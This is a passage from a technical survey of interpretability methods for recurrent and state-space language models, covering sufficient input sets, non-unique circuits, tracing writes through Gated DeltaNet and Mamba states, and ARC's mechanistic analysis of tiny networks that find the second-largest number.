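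*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* avoids the search by training an LSTM to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. The network reads a log of events, such as the steps in a loan application, and predicts the next one. It also gives each input feature a score between 0 and 1 and selects those that score at least 0.5. During training, a second run keeps the selected features and replaces the others with random values. Training penalizes the network if this changes its prediction, and also if it selects too many features.

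On four datasets, 61% to 81% of the LSTM's sets passed a sufficiency check when the penalty on size was weak. Anchors, a search method that works on an ordinary trained network, produced a passing set for 2% to 16% of predictions. It often failed to finish within ten minutes, whereas the LSTM needed less than a hundredth of a second. The LSTM's predictions were about as accurate as before on two datasets, more accurate on one and slightly less accurate on another.

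This is the closest recurrent counterpart to greedy rationalization, but the logs were short, averaging between 4.5 and 8.7 events. The sets consist of individual features, such as the time of day of one event, so they don't directly show how many events matter. Even with training aimed at sufficiency, at least 19% of the sets failed the check.

### Whether influence is sparse

These methods are useful only if small sufficient sets of inputs exist. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much recent text three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. They started with the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones until the model confidently predicted the right token. For 75–80% of predictions, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough, including in documents of up to 7,000 tokens.

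Each of those stretches is a sufficient set, so the smallest sufficient set for most of these predictions has at most 96 tokens and may have far fewer. If a prediction depends on a single word from 5,000 tokens back, the stretch has to include everything in between, so the measure can make the prediction look less sparse than it is.

But Vakilian and colleagues counted only predictions that were correct and confident with the full text, and these may be easier than average. When they required the probabilities of all likely next tokens to stay close to their original values, the models needed more text. Under the strictest threshold, a sizeable group of predictions needed almost the entire text, mainly in the shorter documents.

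Some computations use every input. Parity, for example, is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, so flipping any digit changes the answer. A recurrent network can compute it with a single unit that switches between two values whenever a 1 arrives. Majority, meaning whether there are more 1s than 0s, needs only a running count. Vafa and colleagues tested their extra training on majority over 17 digits. Without it, a small transformer was too confident about the answer when given only a few of the digits.

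The size of the smallest sufficient set for these two functions depends almost entirely on the test:

| What happens to the other digits | Majority of 17 | Parity of 17 |
|---|---:|---:|
| They become 0 | 0 or 9 | 0 or 1 |
| They are random, and the answer must stay the most likely | 1 | 17 |
| They can take any values, and the answer must never change | 9 | 17 |

If omitted digits are replaced with a baseline of 0, keeping a single 1 is enough to reproduce an odd parity, and an even parity can be reproduced without keeping any digits. A table built this way would look extremely sparse even though parity depends on every digit.

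The test in greedy rationalization can accept too few inputs when the task is to find the majority among 17 binary digits. If one digit is known to be a 1 and the other 16 are random, the chance of a majority of 1s is about 60%. Since 1 is then the more likely answer, that single digit would count as a sufficient explanation for a model that handles missing digits perfectly. The strictest version of the test requires the chosen digits to guarantee the result, which takes nine matching digits, more than half the input. A short list of inputs is therefore weak evidence that only a few inputs influence the prediction, unless the list passes a demanding test.

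Training can make a model's attention connections much sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave every attention connection between two tokens an on-off switch. They then trained existing models to switch off as many as possible while keeping the prediction error below a set limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%. The error rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 for OLMo.

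A circuit is a group of internal parts that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Circuits that explained 90% of the preference for the right answer needed between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention connections in the sparse models than in the originals. On a letter-copying task, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. In a small model trained to add two-digit numbers, the ordinary version spread information about each digit over all the positions. The version trained with a penalty on connections first attended to the digits being added, then to the carry only when there was one.

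This shows that dependence can be made sparse with little loss of accuracy, but the larger circuits in the original models suggest that it was not sparse to begin with. Even a model with few connections per head can draw on many inputs, because influence passes through many heads and layers. Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, and say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention require more study.

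### Whether there is one right set

Even if small sets exist, the same prediction may have many of them. The best evidence for this comes from circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must choose between two names. For example, the right answer after "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" is "Anna". They searched for a circuit that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections.

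The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right every time. Only 96 connections appeared in both, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Twenty searches with the penalty produced circuits with 11 connections in common. Without the penalty, twenty searches from different random starting points produced circuits with 20 in common, so the penalty is not the main reason the circuits differ.

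Those 11 shared connections led Chen and colleagues to a circuit with only three, which was right 86.7% of the time by itself. In the full model, cutting any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing them one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. The three are not completely replaceable, however. When all three were forbidden, the search found good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, but none that did well on both.

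This freedom comes partly from a loose test. With another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the overlap between two circuits fell as low as 6.4% when a circuit only had to get the task right. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%, and the circuits were larger. If input sets behave the same way, a stricter test will produce longer lists that vary less from one search to the next.

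### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Those circuits came from a transformer. Jiang and Zhang (2026, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*) found a similar problem in Mamba-2, a recurrent model. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token writes to the state. In some heads, the gate opens unusually wide for tokens that mark a boundary, such as the start of a text or a new line. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink and asked whether the heads that show it most clearly are the ones responsible for the model's behavior.

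Set A contained the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start-of-text marker, and Set B contained an equal number of the most active heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads and the two shared only 13. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each had 251 and they shared 11.

Jiang and Zhang then suppressed each set and measured how much worse the model predicted either the first eight tokens after the start marker or the new lines. They also removed the shared heads from each set and tested the remaining heads. The table gives the increase in the model's error, in nats, beyond the increase from suppressing a random set of the same size. One extra nat means the probability of the right token falls to a little over a third of what it was.

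| Model and tokens scored | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In the larger model, the two sets had comparable effects although they were almost completely different. The last row is the clearest evidence that no single set is the right one, because both sets still mattered without the heads they shared. The row above it is weaker evidence, because almost all of set B's effect came from the 13 heads it shared with set A. In the smaller model, set B had a much larger effect than set A, and set A without the shared heads mattered less than random heads did.

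The gates were a poor indicator of the cause. Changing the input-dependent part of the gate in the heads of set A moved the error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The change to the gates was fairly mild, because it left a learned constant in place and so did not shut them. But it affected the signal that Jiang and Zhang had used to choose the heads.

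The heads in set A matter for the model's behaviour. When the larger model had to recall a fact planted in about a thousand tokens of text, suppressing these heads reduced its successes from 30 out of 30 to none. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads caused no failures.

In the older Mamba-1, by contrast, the units that responded to the start marker also accounted for much of the effect, and changing their gates made predictions at the start of a text noticeably worse. Jiang and Zhang suspect the difference arises because each Mamba-2 head shares one gate among many channels, while each Mamba-1 channel has its own. Their experiments did not isolate that cause or include hybrid models.

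The study selects heads, not inputs, so it does not show that a Mamba-2 prediction has several sufficient sets of words. But its test would work for inputs too. A researcher could run two different searches on the same prediction, remove the inputs that both found, and check whether the remaining inputs from each search still have an effect.

The result for the gates is also a reason for caution about using gate values to shortlist inputs. *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* (2025) uses the same kind of gate value to judge which parts of an image are important enough to keep. Doing the same in a language model would take little compute, but a token that writes strongly to the state may have little effect on a particular prediction.

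When there are several smallest sets, one option is to look for all of them. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a search to recover a whole family of minimal circuits instead of a single one. For inputs, the family could be large. If 12 of the 17 digits in the majority example are 1s, any nine of those 1s guarantee the result, which gives 220 equally small sets. A table could summarise the sets by recording how often each input appears. Each of the twelve 1s would appear in 165 sets, and the five 0s in none.

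## Following one input through the recurrent state

Searching for a sufficient set takes many runs because the search uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A model with gated linear recurrences computes every gate during an ordinary run, so a researcher can record the gates from that one run and calculate how much of one token's write remains in the state at a later step. It is much harder to work out how the remaining write affects the prediction of a model with dozens of layers.

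### The Gated DeltaNet update

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define the layer with two equations:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The state S is a grid of numbers, and o is the layer's output. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers (the key k, the value v and the query q) and two gates, α and β, which are between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The product v kᵀ is a grid of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k.

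The key works like an address and the value like the content stored there. Suppose the state is empty, both gates are 1, and a token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). A later query of (1, 0) returns (3, 1), and a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). If the next token has the same key and the value (5, 2), the new value replaces the old one completely. If β were 0.5 for that second token, the state would store the average of the two values, and a query of (1, 0) would return (4, 1.5). The forget gate α, when it is below 1, shrinks everything in the state, whatever its key.

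Yang and colleagues point out that newer forget gates, unlike an LSTM's gates, depend only on the layer's input. The keys, values and queries also depend only on that input. A change to the state therefore can't affect later gates in the same layer, so treating those gates as fixed is exact within that layer.

### From a small write to a later logit

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, uses this property to estimate how a small extra write at one position changes a token's logit at a later position. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Young prints the update with rows and columns swapped, but the formula fits the order used above.

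Suppose someone adds ε a bᵀ to the state at step r, where a is the content, b is the address and ε is a small number. As in the running total, later writes cancel when the original state is subtracted from the altered one, which leaves

δSₜ = αₜ δSₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)

One step after the addition, the difference is

δSᵣ₊₁ = ε αᵣ₊₁ a ( b − βᵣ₊₁ (b · kᵣ₊₁) kᵣ₊₁ )ᵀ

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which measures how well they match. The content a has not changed, but the address has lost the part that matches the new token's key, because that token has overwritten some of what was stored there.

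If b hardly matches any of the later keys, the overwriting is negligible and only the forget gates matter:

δSₜ ≈ ε G a bᵀ, where G = αᵣ₊₁ αᵣ₊₂ ··· αₜ

Reading this difference with the query at step t changes the layer's output by

δoₜ ≈ ε G (b · qₜ) a

Finally, the model scores each possible next token by matching its final list of numbers against a list u that belongs to that token. If the change reached that point unaltered, the logit would change by

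Δlogit ≈ ε G (b · qₜ) (a · u)

Apart from the size of the write, the effect is therefore the product of three things: how much the forget gates let through, how well the address matches the later query, and how well the content matches the candidate token.

For example, let ε be 1, b · q be 0.5 and a · u be 4. Without decay, the logit would rise by 2. If every forget gate is 0.95, 36% of the write remains after 20 steps and the logit rises by 0.72, which roughly doubles the token's odds. After 100 steps, 0.6% remains and the logit rises by 0.012.

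### What the formula leaves out

The approximation ignores overwriting, which distinguishes Gated DeltaNet from Mamba-2. Suppose a later token has β = 0.8 and a key whose match with b is 0.5. After that token, a query equal to that token's key matches what is left of b by 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, before the forget gate acts. The approximation would still use 0.5, five times the correct value. It is therefore least accurate when a later token writes to an address and another token then reads from it.

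A program could avoid this omission by updating b exactly at each step, since the model has already computed every key. In Young's experiments, where each key has 128 numbers, the update takes a few hundred multiplications per step.

The last step of the derivation is a bigger simplification. Between the layer's output and the logit, the change passes through an output gate, a normalisation, an output matrix and all the higher layers. To first order, these multiply the change by a Jacobian J, so the last factor should be (J a) · u. Young replaces J a with a and uses G to account for the difference in size. J also describes only how the layer's output at step t affects the prediction at step t. The extra write also changes the layer's outputs at the steps in between, and higher layers can carry those changes forward in their own states.

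### Replacing the model's own writes

Young uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the state as a sum of a few components from a fixed collection. Each component has the same form as a write, a bᵀ, so it can replace one. Young trained 2,048 components on the states of one head in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and 316 of them were active at least once on the validation texts. Young also trained a separate set for each of two other layers.

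The replacement test removes the model's write at a position, inserts the most active learned component there and lets the model continue. One control run deletes the write without replacing it, and another replaces it with a random component that has the same coefficient. Young compares the model's final probabilities with the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. Inserting the learned component gave probabilities closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The table gives the median divergence for each layer.

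| Layer | Learned component | Write deleted | Random component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The result held in all 15 usable heads of layer 9. The component beat deletion at 83% to 93% of positions, depending on the head.

The replacement did better than deletion, but it still changed the model's output substantially. In layers 1 and 17, it caused about 70% as much divergence as deletion. For a typical component in layer 9, the model's top prediction changed at about 40% of positions, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion. These effects are surprisingly large for one write in one head, and they are hard to reconcile with another of Young's tests, in which deleting every activation of 222 components raised the model's error by only 0.005 bits per token.

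It is also unclear what makes a replacement work. Those 222 components resembled the model's own writes and the other 94 did not, but Young found no significant difference in how often the two groups beat deletion. In layer 9, an ordinary sparse autoencoder did as well as the specialised design when each reconstructed state was reduced to its strongest a bᵀ term. The specialised design helped by 6.5 percentage points in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model.

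### How well the formula predicts

Young reports a median R² of 0.98 between the formula's predictions and the measured changes in logits. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that. The main result covers only eight components, but a larger check with 50 components and 500 prompts gave almost the same figure.

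The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted a separate value of G for every combination of prompt, component and candidate token instead of calculating it from the gates alone. The fitted values roughly followed the product of the forget gates, but with so many fitted values, a close fit is weak evidence that the gates predict the effect. The fit also held only for the model's leading candidates, and R² fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

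In a fairer test of the formula, Young chose a target token, calculated which write should raise its logit, added that write at one position and measured the change. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the change was only 0.16, and R² was −0.06. Sparse differentiation needs accurate sizes too, because it has to separate the few inputs that matter from the many with tiny effects.

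Large edits did change what the model wrote. Young added the calculated write at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own writes. Tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Tokens ranked much lower never appeared. At double that strength, the edits worked less well overall. So the formula can find a direction that affects the output, but these writes were much stronger than the ones an influence table would have to trace.

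### Where the method failed

The replacement test also worked in Mamba-2, but not in three other models. Chance is about 50%, and each row below the first comes from a single head.

| Model | Positions tested | Component beat deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

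The failure in Qwen3.5-4B matters most, because that model has the same kind of layer as the smaller one and is far smaller than the leading models. Insufficient training does not seem to be the reason, since the autoencoder reconstructed the state of Qwen3.5-4B more accurately than that of the smaller model. Young concludes that reconstructing the state and matching individual writes are different goals, and proposes training on the writes. The logit formula also failed in Qwen3.5-4B, with an R² of −0.05.

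DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, has no forget gate. Its best components matched the model's writes with a similarity of 0.997 out of 1, but replacing writes with components did no better than deleting them. Young argues that this is because nothing in the state decays, so the state reflects the whole history more than the latest write.

The formula had an R² of −0.07 in Mamba-2, and edits based on it had no effect in 3,600 trials. Young attributes this to a different gate. But in Mamba-2 as Yang and colleagues describe it, each step multiplies the old state by a single number and adds a write, so there is no overwriting for the derivation to leave out. The part of the derivation that follows the state should therefore work better there than in Gated DeltaNet. The problem may be in the route from the layer's output to the logit, or in how Young adapted the formula.

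The components are also unstable. When Young repeated the training from different random starting points, under 1% of the components recurred, although the number of each kind stayed similar. A researcher would therefore have to label each new set from scratch. An influence table could avoid this problem by tracing each token's actual write, βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ, which doesn't require learned components.

### Mamba as implicit attention

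Tracing every actual write through a layer gives a table of token-to-token weights. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived one for the original Mamba. For one channel, a single number per token that the layer processes separately, unrolling the recurrence gives

yᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢ (Aⱼ₊₁ ··· Aᵢ) Bⱼ xⱼ

B controls how input j enters the state, the A's control how much of it remains after each step, and C controls how the state affects the output at position i. The product of these terms is the weight on xⱼ, so the layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, as in attention. Endy and colleagues used weights of this kind when they cut single links between tokens.

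A Mamba layer has hundreds of channels, each with its own table. To get one table for the whole model, Ali and colleagues average the channels within each layer, add the identity matrix to account for the connection that skips the layer, and multiply the layers' tables together. Averaging can hide influence because the weights can be negative. If an input has a weight of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another, the average is zero even though both channels use it.

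The first version covered only the recurrence. A follow-up, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024), added the layer's output gate, activation function and short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it. It also extended the approach to Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin, another gated recurrent design.

Because the weights depend on the inputs, a weighted sum that exactly matches the layer's output for the sequence the model read can give the wrong output if that sequence changes. Suppose a layer multiplies an input by a gate equal to the input itself. For an input of 3, the weight is 3 and the output is 9. If the input falls to 2, keeping the weight at 3 gives 6, but the layer's actual output is 4.

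### Relevance with fixed gates

*MambaLRP*, which adapts relevance propagation to Mamba, deliberately treats the gates as fixed. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) wanted the relevance entering each part of the model to equal the relevance leaving it. They found that multiplying ordinary gradients by the inputs broke this rule in three places: the activation function, the recurrence and the output gate. In the recurrence, they fix this by treating A, B and C as constants during the backward pass. The other two places need similar changes. Explaining each prediction then takes one forward and one backward pass.

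The MambaLRP paper tested each method's relevance scores by removing inputs from most to least relevant, then from least to most relevant, and comparing how the model's score for its answer changed. A larger gap between the two runs means a better ranking. On film reviews, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, the gap was 1.25 for MambaLRP, 0.63 for the better of two methods based on implicit attention, and 0.22 for integrated gradients. Gradient times input did no better than a random ranking.

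Of the three rules, fixing the recurrence mattered most. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues dropped it and kept the other two, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Dropping either of the other rules lowered the scores much less. So gradients that pass through the gates seem to add more noise than information in these models, at least for ranking inputs.

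However, fixing the gates has the same drawback as the 2017 LSTM rule, which missed the moneybag. On ordinary text, cleaner scores may outweigh such errors, but a reset or a negation could be the input a researcher needs to find.

### Measuring interactions between tokens

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) divides each Mamba layer's output at a position into one vector per earlier token and measures each vector's magnitude. This keeps contributions from different channels separate, so positive and negative ones do not cancel.

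The main obstacle is the SiLU activation function that follows the short convolution, because SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. For example, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is about 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's part separately and accept the error. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, the average error was 0.21 per layer in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. Retraining the model without SiLU removed the error and barely affected translation quality, but produced a different model.

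They trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task in which each copied token should depend on the matching original or its neighbours. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best version of their method scored 0.86 for Mamba-2, while the original implicit attention scored 0.49. For Mamba-1, the scores were 0.47 and 0.36.

The translation tests measured how well the scores linked each translated word to its source word. The method's error rates were lowest, at about 0.35 to 0.5, when it used a single layer. Combining all the layers raised them to between 0.60 and 0.76, and MambaLRP beat the method in all six comparisons on Mamba-1. The single-layer result is of limited use because a researcher without reference alignments wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tests also compare the scores with the links people expect, and do not check how the output changes when a source word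 is changed.

### Activation bottlenecks

Other work looks for the parts of a recurrent model that restrict the flow of information. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba as a bottleneck. Removing that layer changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, hundreds of times more than removing either of its neighbours.

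They then looked for directions in the layer's activity that varied strongly with the size of the state updates. They found 668 of a possible 768 and amplified most of them twofold or fivefold. Similar edits improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in a separate check on one instruction-following benchmark, the edit only kept accuracy at the original 72.5%, while the alternatives reduced it.

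This work does not fill in an influence table, because Sunku Mohan and colleagues average implicit attention into one weight per token, which removes the link between a particular earlier token and a particular prediction. The selection is also hardly sparse, at 668 out of 768 (87%). A bottleneck could show researchers where to intervene, but they would still have to find out which tokens' information passes through it. In the state-sink study of Mamba-2, gate signals were a poor guide to which heads mattered, which is a reason to check this by intervention.

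### From one layer to a deep model

The later writes cancel only in the layer where the change begins. In the next layer, the gates, keys and values change too. Let Aₜ stand for αₜ(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) and Wₜ for the write, with a prime for the values after the change. The difference in the next layer's state is

δSₜ = δSₜ₋₁ A′ₜ + Sₜ₋₁ (A′ₜ − Aₜ) + (W′ₜ − Wₜ)

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the last is the change in the new write. Methods with fixed gates omit the middle term, which can be large because it acts on everything the layer has stored. Suppose the next layer's state is a single number, 10, and its forget gate would normally be 0.9, leaving 9. If the altered input lowers the gate to 0.5, only 5 remains. The state is 4 lower than it would have been, although nothing from the original write has entered it.

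The number of routes also grows quickly with depth. Influence traveling from one token to another 20 steps later can move forward in any layer and by any number of steps. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 24 recurrent layers, so there are about 960 billion ways to divide the 20 steps among them, and the attention layers add more routes. Multiplying the layers' tables together, or running one backward pass, adds up all these routes without listing them. But the total is only as accurate as the individual tables, and errors like those in LaTIM's later layers enter every product.

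The methods treat the changing gates differently. MambaLRP covers every layer but holds the gates fixed in all of them. An ordinary gradient, which is a product of Jacobians, includes the gates' response to tiny changes, but it also includes the noise that MambaLRP was designed to remove. Only rerunning the model with an altered input includes the gates' full response.

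## What a working version would have to show

A researcher might have a correct influence table and still not understand how the network works. Sparse differentiation assumes that the influential inputs, collected over many sequences, reveal the computation behind the predictions. Very small recurrent networks are a good test of this assumption, because researchers can choose a task simple enough that they know the right table in advance.

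### Networks that repeat a sequence

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units to repeat sequences of tokens. Each network received between one and nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30, followed by a marker. It then had to output the same tokens in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input.

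The influence table for this task is very sparse. Replacing the third token changes only the third output, so each output depends on just one of the tokens to be repeated. The marker also matters, because it signals when to start. Any network that makes no mistakes must have this table, whatever happens in its hidden state.

Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas about how the state stores the tokens. The simplest was that each position has its own directions in the state, which are weighted combinations of hidden units. Suppose the network reads k, d, m, c in one run and b, f, a, h in another. If positions 1 and 3 have their own directions, copying the values along those directions from the second run into the first should make the network output b, d, a, c. They used training to search for suitable directions while keeping the network's weights fixed.

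Another possibility was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. The network could then look up the token it had just produced and output the one that followed it.

The third idea came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, the gates of different units shut sharply at different positions. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

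In a simple example of storage by scale, a network holds the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. It outputs the largest part, 4, and subtracts it to leave 0.72, whose largest part gives the next output, 7. Subtracting 0.2 from 4.72 changes the second digit from 7 to 5, giving 4.52. Another network could store the same digits in three separate units, as (4, 7, 2). In both networks, setting any one digit to 0 changes only the matching output, so their influence tables are identical.

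The real networks do this with lists of numbers. Each kind of token has its own list, and the state is roughly the sum of these lists, each scaled according to the token's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer with each output. To replace a stored token, the researchers subtracted the old token's list and added the new one's, both scaled for that position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

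| Hidden units | Sequences repeated correctly | Directions for single tokens | Directions for pairs | Scaled replacement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks evidently store tokens by scale. When Csordás and colleagues held the main scaling parameters constant instead of fitting them, the success rate for the 64-unit network fell from 87% to 21%. The search for directions worked in small networks that had learned to repeat sequences without receiving their own outputs, so a flaw in the search probably didn't cause its failure here.

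Storing by scale also reduces the number of directions a network has to distinguish. Csordás and colleagues estimate that it needs only 30, compared with about 300 if every combination of token and position had its own direction.

The networks with 128 and 1,024 units both repeated practically every sequence correctly, so their influence tables must be almost the same. Yet copying along single-token directions worked 1% of the time in the smaller network and 100% in the larger. The table shows that both networks output the token from the same position, but not how the state stores the tokens. It is therefore enough for tracing where an output came from, but not for editing the stored sequence.

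Adding entries for the fed-back tokens to the table might show a little more, but it might not distinguish an onion network from one that stores pairs, because both need the token they have just produced. An onion network needs it to remove that token from the state, and decoders without this feedback could not recover the sequence.

An intervention can also succeed when the network doesn't store information the way the intervention assumes. Scaled replacement worked 94% of the time in the largest network, even though that network has a separate set of directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that a scaling rule can approximate this network's gates closely enough to work, because the gates also close in order.

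The study covers only gated recurrent units and one artificial task. An onion representation gives access to tokens in a fixed order, so it would suit few real tasks. Csordás and colleagues think similar storage could occur in state space models, but they did not test any.

### The second-largest number

Repeating a sequence is an easy test for sparse differentiation, because the position always determines which input is influential. AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, provides a harder test. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. It was designed to provide test cases for researchers who hope to understand networks completely.

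ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 5, 4, the answer is the third position. Each network has one layer of ReLU units and no bias terms. With d hidden units and a sequence of n numbers, it has d weights for the input, d² for the state and nd for the readout. A network with two hidden units that reads two numbers therefore has 10 parameters, and one with 16 units that reads ten numbers has 432.

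The right answer has a sparse explanation. Replacing the largest or second-largest input with a very low number changes the answer, but replacing any other input this way doesn't. So the list for a perfect network should contain those two inputs, wherever they are.

### Mechanistic estimates

ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it leads to a good estimate of the network's performance. The estimate must be mechanistic, meaning it follows deductively from the network's weights and structure. Running the network on a thousand random sequences and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, but doesn't explain the result. Before any analysis, someone could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time, which is a mechanistic but very crude estimate.

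ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how strict this standard is. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average output, but the function returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. If the inputs are 20-bit strings, of which there are about a million, a mechanistic method would estimate 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, because the hundred results provide no structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs.

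This is a problem for sparse differentiation because its lists come from running the network on particular sequences. A thousand lists with the same pattern are good evidence for a rule, but by ARC's standard the rule can't support an estimate until someone derives it from the weights.

The lists could still help as hints. ARC gives the example of a circuit that reads 100 bits but whose output depends on only the first ten. Given that hint, an estimator can compute the exact average output by checking the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits instead of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. In a recurrent network, however, the influential inputs usually change from one sequence to the next, so an estimator would also need a rule for which inputs matter in each sequence.

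One of the two ways ARC evaluates estimates is to compare their average squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given a suitable hint about the network's structure. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

The other is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. An explanation adds to the total whenever it relies on a check that could easily have come out differently, such as whether a weight is positive. Any surprise left in the network's accuracy after the explanation is added too. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of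 optimisation that went into selecting it during training.

### Ten parameters and 32 parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Like the hand-built two-neuron network, it picks x₁ when the score difference Δ is positive. Because the network has only ReLU units and no constants, the possible pairs of numbers fall into regions bounded by straight lines from the origin. Within each region

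Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where both coefficients are positive but differ from region to region. There are six regions. In four of them, one coefficient is larger in just the way needed to make the answer right. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, so the answer there depends on how closely the coefficients match. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in a thin wedge beside that line, which covers about 1 in 13,000 of all directions from the origin.

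This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four state weights is above or below 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in four of the regions
- 22 bits for the two close matches, at 11 bits each

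The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, mostly to make the coefficients match, so it considers this network fully understood. The analysis also led to the hand-built version, which is always right.

The explanation does not depend on sparsity. Both inputs matter for nearly every pair, so a list of influential inputs would be the same for a network that picked the larger number. The signs and exact sizes of the derivatives do contain the answer, as in the hand-built version.

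The second network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC no longer considered it acceptable to check every region separately, so it used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

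### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Each unit can be active or inactive at each of ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ activation patterns, too many to check. ARC looked for recognisable features in the hidden state instead.

Four of the units, which ARC numbers 2, 4, 6 and 7, form a nearly separate circuit. After ARC rescaled the units, their updates were approximately

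n₂′ = n₂ + n₄

n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

n₆′ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

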